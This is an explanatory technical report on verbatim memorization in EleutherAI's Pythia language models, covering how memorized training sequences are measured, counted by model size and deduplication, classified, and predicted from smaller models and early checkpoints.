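# Memorization in the Pythia language models: predicting, locating and removing known training sequences

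## Pythia's training record and how memorization is measured

A language model is said to have memorized a passage of its training text when it reproduces the passage word for word. Pythia is a family of open language models released in 2023 by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI also published the models' training text, the order in which it was used, and copies of each model saved at intervals during training. If a Pythia model reproduces a passage, researchers can therefore look up when it was trained on that passage, which is possible with few other language models.

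Memorization matters in practice because of what the passages contain. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) gives personal information as the most obvious case. A model that has memorized someone's details can leak them to a stranger, and a developer who finds this out after training may have to discard a model that otherwise works. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) adds copyright and data protection as concerns. Some memorization is desirable, since a model that retains facts is less likely to make them up.

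Most models do not allow a clean study of memorization. Many developers do not release their training text, so outsiders cannot check whether a passage was in it. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) recount how they learned what the commercial model Jurassic-1 had trained on by extracting pieces of the text from it, which its developers confirmed privately only afterward. Open models had limitations too. The models in GPT-Neo, an earlier family, trained on slightly different data in different orders, so if the largest one memorizes a passage and the smallest does not, size is only one possible reason. Some models in the BLOOM family were released with only three partly trained versions, and the Cerebras-GPT family was released with none.

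### How a transformer works and learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pythia's models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The embedding passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to those numbers, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities.

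Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For instance, a head might retrieve whatever followed the last occurrence of the same word. The MLP processes each position separately, and its hidden units are called MLP neurons. A neuron becomes active when its input fits a certain pattern, and its activity changes what the layer adds. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, whereas in many transformers the MLP runs after the attention heads.

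The model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which start out random. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of error: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, the exponential of the loss.) For each weight, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The simplest training rule moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

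$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, g$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights before and after the step, $g$ for the gradient of the loss on the current batch of text, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, which refines this rule by using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Those averages make up most of the optimizer state.

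Researchers can use ablation to find out what a component of a trained model does. They switch off an attention head or neuron, usually by setting its output to zero, and see what changes. If the model no longer reproduces one memorized passage but generates other text as before, that component mattered for the passage.

### The suite and its data

Pythia's main suite has eight sizes. EleutherAI names them by their total number of parameters, and they differ in depth and width as follows.

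| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Heads in total | Numbers per embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 512 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 5,120 |

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, a public, mostly English collection of datasets that includes academic papers, code and web pages. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens when split with Pythia's tokenizer. EleutherAI trained each model size twice, once on the original Pile (the "standard" models) and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents (the deduplicated models). It removed the near-duplicates with MinHashLSH, a method that estimates the overlap between documents from short fingerprints, using a similarity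 threshold of 0.87. This left about 207 billion tokens. Because the method compares whole documents, a licence notice pasted into thousands of otherwise different files can remain in the deduplicated copy.

Before training, EleutherAI shuffled the documents and packed them end to end into training sequences of 2,048 tokens. The stored sequences have 2,049 tokens because the extra one is the target for the model's last prediction. Lesci and colleagues point out that no marker separates one document from the next, so a training sequence can hold several unrelated documents and often begins in the middle of one. The tokenized files also don't label which part of the Pile a sequence came from.

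Training ran for 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences (2,097,152 tokens), for a total of just under 300 billion tokens. Within each version of the data, models of every size trained on the same sequences in the same order, with the probable exception of the 2.8B model, for reasons given below. So when the 12B model memorizes a sequence and the 1.4B model does not, a difference in data cannot be the cause. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps until the end.

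The effect of training order can't be measured from models that all saw the data in the same order, so EleutherAI later trained nine more copies of each of five small standard models, from 14M to 410M parameters, using a different random seed for each copy. EleutherAI separately released the index files for ten alternative shuffles as *pile preshuffled seeds*.

### Looking up a sequence

The project's instructions, in a copy stored by Ecosyste.ms in March 2025, describe a batch viewer script that writes out the sequences used in training between two chosen steps. EleutherAI supplies the text already tokenized and shuffled, and recommends using those files instead of retokenizing the Pile to ensure that the original order is kept.

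Suppose that a standard model recites sequence number 50,000,000, counting from zero. Dividing by the batch size gives

$$50{,}000{,}000 \div 1{,}024 = 48{,}828.125$$

so the sequence sits in batch 48,828, at position 128. The checkpoint at step 48,000 comes too early to have trained on it. The one at step 49,000 is the first evenly spaced checkpoint that has, and the model had by then taken 171 further steps. The same answer holds for the other standard sizes.

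The lookup identifies the exact batch that contained a sequence, but comparing checkpoints doesn't isolate that batch's effect. A model trains on 1,024,000 sequences between two neighbouring checkpoints, and any difference between the checkpoints reflects all of them. The step number also may not mark the model's first exposure to the wording, because the standard Pile contains duplicates and another sequence may have included the same passage thousands of steps earlier.

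### Gaps and errors in the record

The checkpoints that most researchers download contain only the weights. According to the March 2025 instructions, EleutherAI had put the optimizer state online for the final step only, and anyone who wanted it for other steps had to request it. Without the running averages stored in the optimizer state, researchers can't calculate exactly how far a given batch moved the weights, so they have to estimate those averages. EleutherAI has since released the optimizer state of the 1B model for all 154 checkpoints, in *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*.

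For the deduplicated models, a sequence number from late in training may point to text the model had already trained on under another number. EleutherAI wanted these models to train on as many tokens as the standard ones, which did not quite finish a single pass through their data. The deduplicated text has only 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times, training on nearly half of it twice. Lesci and colleagues note that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, because the packing can cut the documents at different points.

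The exact end of the first pass is unclear. Dividing 207 billion tokens by the batch size puts it near step 98,700. Lesci and colleagues end their main analysis at step 95,000 and assign the last 48,000 steps to the second pass, without showing how they arrived at the figure. They may have divided 143,000 steps by the rounded 1.5 passes, which gives 95,333, but the ratio of the token counts is closer to 1.45. The difference has little effect on their main analysis, because stopping early leaves out about 3,700 steps of text that was probably new to the models and includes no repeats. It matters more to anyone who compares checkpoints just before and just after the boundary, as the Pythia paper suggests, because a comparison around step 95,000 would fall entirely within the first pass.

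The 2.8B models need more caution than the rest. Lesci and colleagues left this size out because they suspected that its checkpoints did not match the data order. A research post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, followed this up by restarting the deduplicated 2.8B model from its published step-0 weights on each version of the Pile and comparing the results with EleutherAI's checkpoints. The standard Pile consistently gave the closer match, but by tiny margins. In the closest reproduction, the cosine similarity (1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction) was 0.999994 for the standard Pile and 0.999992 for the deduplicated one. The same test on the deduplicated 70M model favoured the deduplicated Pile, as it should if the method works. The post describes the evidence that the "deduplicated" 2.8B model trained on the standard Pile as "convincing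 but not conclusive", which seems about right.

The post also reports corrupt files for the standard 2.8B model. Depending on the file format, users who requested a particular checkpoint got either the same weights at every step or the deduplicated model's weights. EleutherAI was repairing the files at the time of the post, so results for this model may depend on when the researchers downloaded the files.

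Even with a correct record of what text the model was trained on and when, rerunning the training on other hardware will produce somewhat different weights. In the same experiments, the 70M model was restarted from step 0 on the right data, and after 1,000 steps its cosine similarity with EleutherAI's checkpoint had fallen to 0.933. The likely cause is small rounding differences, which arise when a different number of processors adds up the gradients and which accumulate during training.

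Pythia has two versions that are easy to confuse by name. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to remove inconsistencies between sizes and released the new version in April 2023. The original models remain online under the label "v0", and three of those sizes were trained for half as many steps with batches twice as large.

### Testing for memorization

Most of the Pythia studies test memorization by prompting the model with the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and generating the next 32 by greedy decoding, which always picks the token the model rates most probable. If all 32 generated tokens match the original, the sequence is 32-extractable. In this report, "memorized" means 32-extractable unless another test is named. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so repeating the test on the same model should give the same result.

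The all-or-nothing verdict hides near misses. Biderman and colleagues therefore also compute a memorization score, the share of continuation tokens that match position by position:

$$\text{score}(M, N) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(S_{M+i} = G_{M+i}\right)$$

$M$ is the length of the prompt and $N$ the length of the continuation, both 32 here. $S$ is the training sequence, and $G$ is the text with the model's continuation. The bold 1 equals 1 when the tokens match and 0 otherwise. A 32-extractable sequence has a score of 1.

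In one of the paper's made-up examples, the true ten-token continuation is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud", and the model writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". Most of the right words appear, but every token after the full stop is in the wrong position, so only the first three count and the score is 0.3. A model can therefore score close to zero if it recovers only the gist of a passage, or if it adds or drops a word early on and then continues correctly. The score measures verbatim copying, so it will miss a secret leaked in slightly different words.

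In the paper that introduced the suite, Biderman and colleagues write that they chose the length of 32 "largely arbitrarily", since trying all reasonable combinations of prompt and continuation lengths would have taken about as much compute as training the models again. They also tested only the first 64 tokens of each sequence to save compute. Running text through a model without updating it takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so running all the data through several checkpoints would soon have taken more compute than the original training.

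Those 64 tokens are about 3 percent of a sequence. A sequence that fails the test may still contain a memorized passage further on, so the counts (about 1.6 percent of all sequences for the standard 12B model) measure memorization only at the beginnings of sequences. There is little reason to think that the beginnings are unusual, because the packing cuts the text at more or less arbitrary points. But finding out whether the model memorized a particular paragraph requires testing that paragraph.

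The test can also err in the other direction, by counting a text as memorized when the model may have continued it correctly only because it is easy to predict. Lesci and colleagues observe that extractability is evidence of memorization only if we assume the model would have failed without training on the sequence. They find this assumption reasonable for long and complex strings and doubtful for short or simple ones. For example, a model could score 1 on a table that counts upwards by one without ever having trained on it.

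## What Pythia memorized: counts over the whole training set

The standard 12B model memorized 1.62 percent of its training sequences, or about 2.4 million out of 146 million. Biderman and colleagues counted these by running the 32-token test on the opening of every sequence. Anyone can download the lists of memorized sequences from EleutherAI's *pythia-memorized-evals*, and later researchers have used them to study what kinds of text the models memorize.

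### Model size and deduplication

The rates for the smaller standard models follow from two percentages that Biderman and colleagues report for each size. For example, the 12B model memorized 95.6 percent of the sequences that the 70M model memorized, and these shared sequences made up 19.7 percent of the 12B model's total. Both percentages describe the same set of sequences, so the 70M model's rate must be

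$$1.62\% \times \frac{0.197}{0.956} \approx 0.33\%$$

The counts for the deduplicated models come from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024). The paper leaves out the 160M model because its list was an outlier, possibly due to a bug. Dividing the counts by the 146.4 million training sequences gives the rates for the other sizes.

| Model | Standard: share memorized | Deduplicated: share memorized | Deduplicated: number memorized |
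|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.33% | 0.28% | 411,448 |
| 160M | 0.49% | – | – |
| 410M | 0.69% | 0.55% | 811,040 |
| 1B | 0.89% | 0.71% | 1,032,872 |
| 1.4B | 0.97% | 0.72% | 1,048,104 |
| 2.8B | 1.17% | 0.93% | 1,355,216 |
| 6.9B | 1.46% | 1.15% | 1,680,296 |
| 12B | 1.62% | 1.28% | 1,871,216 |

Memorization rises with size, but much more slowly than the number of parameters. The standard 12B model has about 170 times as many parameters as the 70M model and memorized about five times as many sequences. (The 2.8B row is less certain than the others, since the "deduplicated" model of that size probably trained on the standard Pile.)

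Deduplication lowered the memorization rate by about a fifth at most model sizes. Biderman and colleagues call the reduction slight and suggest that the deduplicated models' extra half pass over their data may have offset some of the benefit. Their figures for partly trained models offer little support for this. By the same arithmetic, the standard 12B model had memorized about 1.26 percent of the sequences it had trained on by 58 percent of the way through training. The deduplicated model, which had not yet started to repeat its data, had memorized about 1.0 percent. By the end of training, when the deduplicated model had repeated nearly half its data, the rates were 1.62 and 1.28 percent. If the repetition had offset much of the benefit, the gap should have narrowed, but it stayed at about a fifth.

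Two other reasons for the small reduction seem more likely. First, some repeated text, such as licence notices, survived the removal of near-duplicate documents. Second, the counts are of sequences, not distinct texts. A licence that appears in thousands of files will appear at the start of many training sequences, and each adds one to the total. Removing copies of a document can therefore lower the count even if the model still memorizes the same text.

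### The spike at a score of 1

For the largest models, Biderman and colleagues also found a large spike in the number of sequences at a memorization score of 1. They had expected the number of sequences to fall roughly exponentially as the score rose, because they assumed that a model of a given size has a constant chance of predicting each next token correctly.

Some pile-up at 1 is unavoidable, because the test stops after 32 tokens and a continuation that would have gone on correctly for 200 tokens gets the same score as one that would have failed at the 33rd. But a constant chance can't produce a spike this large. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

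$$P(\text{all 32 correct}) = p^{32}$$

With $p = 0.5$, this probability is about one in 4.3 billion, so a training set of 146 million sequences would probably contain no memorized ones. To reach 1.62 percent, $p$ would have to be about 0.88 for every token of every sequence. The model would typically continue ordinary text correctly for several tokens before its first mistake, which is far better than language models do.

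So the chance of an error must differ between sequences. The model soon makes an error on most of them, but makes almost none on a small group. If $p$ is 0.999 for a sequence, the model has a 97 percent chance of completing all 32 tokens.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that the typical memorized passage continues well beyond the 32 tokens they tested. A 32-token cut-off would be a poor choice if most memorized sequences only just reached it. They also repeated the comparison between model sizes with 64 matching tokens required, and got roughly the same results.

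### Training order and the Poisson test

In the paper that introduced the suite, Biderman and colleagues tested whether a sequence's place in the training order affects how likely the model is to memorize it. Several of them had thought of a transformer as adding new information to an internal space and then reworking the whole space into a better representation. If so, the model should memorize late sequences more often than early ones, because it has had less time to absorb them. A developer could then reduce the risk from sensitive text by placing it earlier in training.

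To test this, they divided the training order into slices of 512 sequences, which is half of one Pythia batch, and counted the memorized sequences in each slice. If every sequence has the same small chance of ending up memorized, wherever it comes in the order, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution. This distribution describes how many independent events fall in an interval when they occur at a constant average rate:

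$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

$P(k)$ is the share of slices that contain exactly $k$ memorized sequences, and $\lambda$ is the average number per slice. For the standard 12B model, $\lambda$ is about $512 \times 0.0162 = 8.3$, so about 14 percent of the slices should contain exactly eight.

They then compared the real counts with the best-fitting Poisson distribution on a quantile-quantile plot, which pairs values of the same rank, such as the two medians or the two 99th percentiles. The points lie on a diagonal line if the two distributions agree. If memorized sequences bunched together in one part of training, too many slices would have very high or very low counts, and the points at the ends would bend away from the diagonal.

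The Poisson distribution fitted very well for both versions of the 12B model, and slices of other lengths gave similar results. Biderman and colleagues therefore rejected their hypothesis and concluded that training order has little effect on memorization. This means developers can't prevent memorization by placing sensitive text at the beginning or end of training. The paper still recommends placing it at the beginning, because developers then have a better chance of noticing memorization in a partly trained model.

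The result rules out strong bunching, but the plot is a weak test for a gradual trend because it discards the order of the slices. If the chance of memorization rose steadily from 10 percent below average at the start of training to 10 percent above average at the end, the standard deviation of the counts would increase by only about 1.4 percent, which would be very hard to see. Plotting the counts against the training step would show such a trend much more clearly.

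Duplicates also hide the effect of training order. Most memorized text appears many times in the Pile, and EleutherAI shuffled the documents, so the copies are spread across training. The position of one copy therefore doesn't reliably show when the model last trained on the text. An effect of order would be easier to find among rare sequences. Later studies that compare a model before and after it trains on a sequence find that order matters.

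### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A model might reproduce a passage because it trained on thousands of copies, or because the passage is a list of consecutive numbers. To separate such cases, Prashanth and colleagues sort the deduplicated models' memorized sequences into three classes. A sequence is a recitation if its 32-token continuation occurs more than five times in the training data. It is a reconstruction if the continuation occurs five times or fewer and the text follows a simple template. Every other memorized sequence is a recollection.

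The template check covers only repeating text ("Go Go Go") and text with numbers that go up in regular steps. A program splits the text into pieces, converts hexadecimal numbers to ordinary ones, and looks for a cycle in which each piece stays the same or changes by a fixed amount. For example, it can recognize "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" as two interleaved series.

Prashanth and colleagues chose the cut-off for recitation by comparing the perplexity of memorized and unmemorized sequences at each number of copies. The difference was greatest at six copies and almost disappeared for heavily duplicated text. They also tried cut-offs of one and ten copies when predicting memorization, but neither did better overall.

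In Prashanth and colleagues' examples, a Bible verse with 175 copies is a recitation, and so is a list of standard Java methods with 18,963. A run of the numbers from 181 to 202 is a reconstruction. The recollections are harder to interpret. One is another Bible passage, with four copies in that exact wording, and they suspect that the model has memorized the small differences between translations. Many of the recollected code samples follow templates that the program doesn't detect, such as a series of functions that differ only in a number. Recollection therefore covers whatever the other two rules miss, including text that appears many times in the training set in slightly different forms.

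Recitation makes up most of the total at every size. The following shares come from the published counts.

| Model | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| 410M | 85.2% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| 1B | 85.0% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 1.4B | 84.7% | 4.7% | 10.6% |
| 2.8B | 84.2% | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| 6.9B | 84.3% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| 12B | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

Recollection grows fastest with model size. The 12B model has about 13.5 times as many recollections as the 70M model, 4.3 times as many recitations and 1.8 times as many reconstructions. Prashanth and colleagues take this to mean that larger models memorize more rare text, and that even the smallest model has learned to continue simple templates almost as well as the largest. In all three classes, code is more likely to be memorized than ordinary prose.

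The paper itself prints different percentages for the final 12B model: 84.56 for recitation, 4.10 for reconstruction and 11.34 for recollection. These don't match the counts printed beside them. By the counts, reconstruction went from 3.0 percent to 2.9 percent after the 86 percent point in training, so the sudden rise that Prashanth and colleagues report over that period probably didn't happen. They conjecture that the rise came from a breakthrough in the model's handling of complex templates.

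The paper's account of growth over time has a similar problem. It describes the growth in memorized sequences as "sub-linear", but the 12B model's total rose from 163,418 at 16 percent of training to 852,068 at 58 percent and 1,871,216 at the end. These totals seem to cover only the sequences that the model had trained on by each point, so the memorized share of those sequences rose from about 0.7 percent to 1.0 percent and then 1.28 percent. Most of this rise came before the model began to repeat its data. The rise also fits the Poisson result. The final model's memorized sequences are spread evenly over the training order, so many early sequences must have become extractable long after the model trained on them.

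Prashanth and colleagues argue that repeated exposure to duplicated text can't be the only reason for the growth, because recitation's share falls slightly during training while recollection's share, calculated from the counts, rises from 10.9 to 13.3 percent. They are right that it isn't the only reason, but it could easily be the main one, since recitations still account for 84 percent of the sequences added between the earliest of these checkpoints and the end of training.

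### Which features predict memorization

To find out what distinguishes memorized sequences, Prashanth and colleagues used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features included the number of copies, the number of similar texts, the frequency of individual tokens, how much the text can be compressed, and the model's perplexity on the prompt and the continuation. They fitted a separate regression for each class, using memorized sequences and a random sample of the Pile.

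For rare text that follows no template, more copies made memorization more likely and rare tokens made it less likely. For text with more than five copies, further copies made hardly any difference. Low perplexity on the continuation correlated with memorization in all three classes. This correlation is partly circular, because memorizing a continuation lowers the model's perplexity on it.

The findings on prompts are less clear. For recitation and recollection, the regression weights link surprising prompts with memorization, and Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual prompt works like a unique index entry for the text that follows. In their introduction, however, they write that predictable prompts enable recitation. The regressions include perplexity for the prompt, the continuation and the two together. These three measures overlap heavily, so the weight on any one of them is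 hard to interpret. The researchers also warn that regression weights can mislead, and they add separate statistical tests of each feature.

The three regressions together predicted memorization more accurately than a single regression for all sequences, and their probabilities were better calibrated. The exception was recollection, where many of the sequences that the split model predicted as memorized were not. Prashanth and colleagues also had a program search for the best three-way split, to check that the advantage didn't come just from fitting three regressions instead of one. The program chose a split by compressibility and number of copies, which did slightly better than the single regression on most measures but mostly worse than the researchers' own classes. This is a useful check, but the program could only place cut-offs at the quartiles of each feature, so it may not have been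 able to try one at five copies.

### Reproducing the lists

All these results depend on the released lists, and other researchers who repeat the test don't get exactly the same results. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled listed sequences for deduplicated models from 160M to 6.9B parameters. For about 10 to 20 percent of the sampled sequences, they could not confirm that the sequence was 32-extractable.

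Eichin and colleagues think the likely cause is small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used to make the original lists. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and one changed token is enough to fail the test. If each token independently had a chance of between one in 300 and one in 140 of changing, 10 to 20 percent of 32-token continuations would fail. As this explanation predicts, they found that only a small fraction of tokens failed to match. They didn't rerun the original set-up, so errors in the lists remain possible. EleutherAI has also added a second list for the deduplicated 1B model, labelled "new", so results for that model may depend on which list a researcher used.

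The failure rate for the full lists could be quite different, because Eichin and colleagues drew only 64 memorized sequences for each model and filtered out code and repetitive text. Recollections were half of each sample but make up only about an eighth of the memorized sequences in the larger models. Near-ties should also let some unlisted sequences pass the test on other hardware, so the totals may be more stable than the lists. Rerunning the test first is the safest course for anyone who studies individual sequences. Eichin and colleagues also question whether an exact match over 32 tokens is a robust definition of memorization.

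### Counts and causes

The counts give good evidence that scaling up a model increases memorization, because the different sizes trained on the same sequences in the same order. But EleutherAI used a learning rate about eight times higher for the 70M model than for the 12B model, in line with common practice, so the counts can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the training settings that changed with it.

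These counts are much weaker evidence about why a model reproduces a particular sequence. If EleutherAI had removed one of the 175 copies of the Bible verse, the model would almost certainly still recite it, and it may be able to continue simple runs of numbers without having memorized them. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that recitation and reconstruction might largely disappear under a counterfactual definition of memorization, which depends on how the model would have done without training on the sequence. The association with duplication is also hard to interpret, because heavily copied text is often formulaic and may be easy to continue partly for that reason.

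Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for the causes inside the network. If the classes reflect different mechanisms, their attention patterns should differ. The researchers recorded the attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, in the 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B models. They then trained small image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's class from these weights. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 percent when every prediction is right. When the categories were unmemorized text and the three classes of Prashanth and colleagues, the networks did worst on recollection, with an F1 score of 64.7 percent.

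A simpler division by Dentan and colleagues worked much better. It puts a memorized sequence in the "guess" class if much of its continuation can be inferred from the prompt, and in the "recall" class otherwise. With these two classes and a third class for unmemorized text, the lowest F1 score was 89.0 percent. Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, but the simpler division still scores higher after adjusting for chance (about 84 percent against 53). Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a separate mechanism, that a significant proportion of extractable sequences are guesses, and that memorization after only a few exposures may be an illusion.

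The last conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A model could use the same attention patterns for a text it saw twice and a text it saw a thousand times, and still have memorized both. The experiment also left out the MLPs, where some of the difference might lie. And the "guess" label depends on how much the continuation resembles the prompt. This resemblance makes guessing plausible, but it doesn't show that the model could have produced the continuation without having trained on it. Researchers would have to test an otherwise identical model trained without the sequence.

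## Predicting memorization from smaller models and early checkpoints

Developers who want to prevent memorization need to predict it before the full training run is finished. Biderman and colleagues tested whether fully trained smaller models or early checkpoints of the 12B model could predict which sequences the finished 12B model would memorize. Neither gave reliable predictions unless training them took a sizeable fraction of the compute of the full run.

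### False alarms and misses

The paper describes an engineer who is about to train a model with billions of parameters on a dataset that includes a few sequences the model should not memorize. The engineer knows the order of the data and can save checkpoints at any time. They could try to delete the sequences before training, but filters for personal information miss some cases, and a developer may want to train on copyrighted text without the model memorizing it.

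The engineer predicts that the full model will memorize exactly the sequences that the test model memorized. The table shows the approximate number of sequences in each of the four possible outcomes when the test model is the standard 1.4B model. These numbers follow from the published precision and recall and the 12B model's total of about 2.37 million memorized sequences.

| | 12B model memorized it | 12B model did not |
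|---|---|---|
| 1.4B model memorized it | Correct warning: 1.314 million | False alarm: 0.105 million |
| 1.4B model did not | Miss: 1.058 million | Correct all-clear: 143.9 million |

Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of memorized sequences that got a warning:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1.314}{1.314 + 0.105} = 0.926 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1.314}{1.314 + 1.058} = 0.554$$

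The two kinds of error have very different costs. After a false alarm, the engineer throws away a cheap test run that was in fact fine. After a miss, they pay for the full run and end up with a model that could leak the sensitive text. Biderman and colleagues therefore care mainly about recall and would accept low precision in return. (Recall can't be the only goal, since an engineer who predicted that the model would memorize everything would have a recall of 1 and learn nothing.)

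### Forecasts from smaller models

To compare the cost of different tests, the paper uses a standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training:

$$C = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

For the 12B model, this gives $6 \times 12 \text{ billion} \times 300 \text{ billion}$, or about $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. All sizes trained on the same number of tokens, so training compute is proportional to the number of parameters. A full 1.4B run uses $1.4 / 12$, or about 12 percent, of the compute of the 12B run.

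| Test model | Cost, as a share of the 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1B | 8.3% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8B | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9B | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |

If any of these models memorizes a sequence, the large model nearly always does too, but a smaller model's failure to memorize a sequence is much weaker evidence that the large model won't. Developers typically use small models to predict the behaviour of models 10 to 100 times larger, and over that range the recall is about 0.55 or lower. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against using small models to predict memorization in large ones.

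The same figures show how much the risk falls when a smaller model has not memorized a sequence. The 12B model memorized 1.62 percent of all sequences and 1.31 percent of those that the 70M model had not memorized, so testing the 70M model is almost useless as reassurance. The rate falls to 0.73 percent for sequences that the 1.4B model had not memorized, and to 0.34 percent for those that the 6.9B model had not memorized. If an engineer had 1,000 sensitive sequences typical of the Pile, and the 1.4B model had memorized none of them, the 12B model would still memorize about seven.

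The low recall has a simple cause, which becomes clear when recall is written in terms of precision:

$$\text{recall} = \text{precision} \times \frac{\text{number the test model memorized}}{\text{number the 12B model memorized}}$$

The 1.4B model memorized only about 60 percent as many sequences as the 12B model, so its recall could not have exceeded about 0.60 even if all its predictions had been correct. The smaller models therefore mostly memorized the same text as the 12B model, but less of it.

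This suggests a looser test that treats a sequence as risky if the small model gets, for instance, 20 of the 32 tokens right. It would catch more of the sequences that the large model goes on to memorize but raise more false alarms, a trade the engineer in the paper would welcome. Biderman and colleagues required a perfect score from both the test model and the 12B model, so their tables don't show how much a looser test would improve recall.

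### Forecasts from early checkpoints

For the second approach, Biderman and colleagues compared six checkpoints of the 12B model with its final state. The compute needed to produce a checkpoint is proportional to the amount of training completed.

| Sequences trained on | Cost, as a share of the full run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
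| 65 million | 44% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The 6.9B model's checkpoints predicted its final memorization about equally well, with recall rising from 0.513 to 0.918. In both models, recall passed 0.9 only after more than four-fifths of training, when little compute was left to save.

For a similar amount of compute, smaller models seem to predict the 12B model's memorization better than its early checkpoints do. The full 1.4B run takes 12 percent of the compute of the 12B run and has a recall of 0.554, while the first 12B checkpoint takes 16 percent and has a recall of 0.500. The 6.9B model and the checkpoint at 85 million sequences each take 58 percent, and their recalls are 0.795 and 0.711. However, Biderman and colleagues measured recall on the whole training set for the smaller models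 but only on the first 23 million sequences for the checkpoints, because the earliest checkpoint had not trained on the rest. The final model's memorized sequences are spread evenly over the training order, so the first 23 million may well be typical. Even so, a difference of 0.05 between two different sets is weak evidence that one method is better.

In practice, the restriction to the first 23 million sequences also means that the first checkpoint can't properly forecast memorization for the other 84 percent of the data. The engineer could still prompt it with later sequences, but it would mostly reproduce those that had already appeared elsewhere.

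A checkpoint has one financial advantage that the cost formula leaves out. If the checkpoint passes the test, training continues, so the 16 percent was not an extra expense. A smaller model is an extra expense, although Biderman and colleagues point out that it may be useful as a product in its own right. If the test fails, the smaller model has the advantage, because the engineer can change the data before starting the expensive run. With a checkpoint, the engineer has to write off what the run has already cost.

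As with small models, recall is low mainly because the test model has memorized less. Dividing 0.500 by 0.918 shows that the first checkpoint had memorized only about 54 percent as many of those 23 million sequences as the finished model. The likely reason is that a smaller or less trained model is worse at memorizing, even when it trains on the same text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) resumed training from checkpoints of the 160M and 2.8B models at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 and inserted new sequences into the data. The later checkpoints memorized more of the inserted text, and the larger model memorized more than the smaller one after half as many repetitions.

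Some errors would remain even with a very late checkpoint. Of the sequences that the 12B model had memorized after training on 126 million sequences, 5.7 percent were no longer memorized at the end of training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found similar fluctuation in OLMo-2-1B, another open model. It identified sequences that the model had memorized by step 90,000 and tested them at other checkpoints. The share that the model could reproduce was highest at step 90,000 itself. This would be expected if some sequences are borderline and pass the test at one checkpoint but not at the next. A forecast based on a single checkpoint will include some of these sequences, and so will the final list used to judge it.

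### Irregular scaling curves

Developers often predict the properties of a large model from a scaling law, a curve fitted to the results of smaller runs. Most scaling laws in earlier work are straight lines when compute is on a logarithmic axis, which makes them easy to extend. Biderman and colleagues plotted precision and recall against compute, and neither plot was a straight line. The precision of the partly trained 12B model was also very different from that of the smaller models.

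For recall, the best way to use a fixed compute budget depended on how large the budget was. Below about 1 percent of the compute of the full 12B run, a larger model trained briefly gave better forecasts than a smaller model trained for longer. Between about 1 and 10 percent, model size made no difference. Above about 10 percent, the smallest model that could use up the budget was best. An engineer who picked the best of several designs at a very low budget would therefore choose the wrong design for a larger budget.

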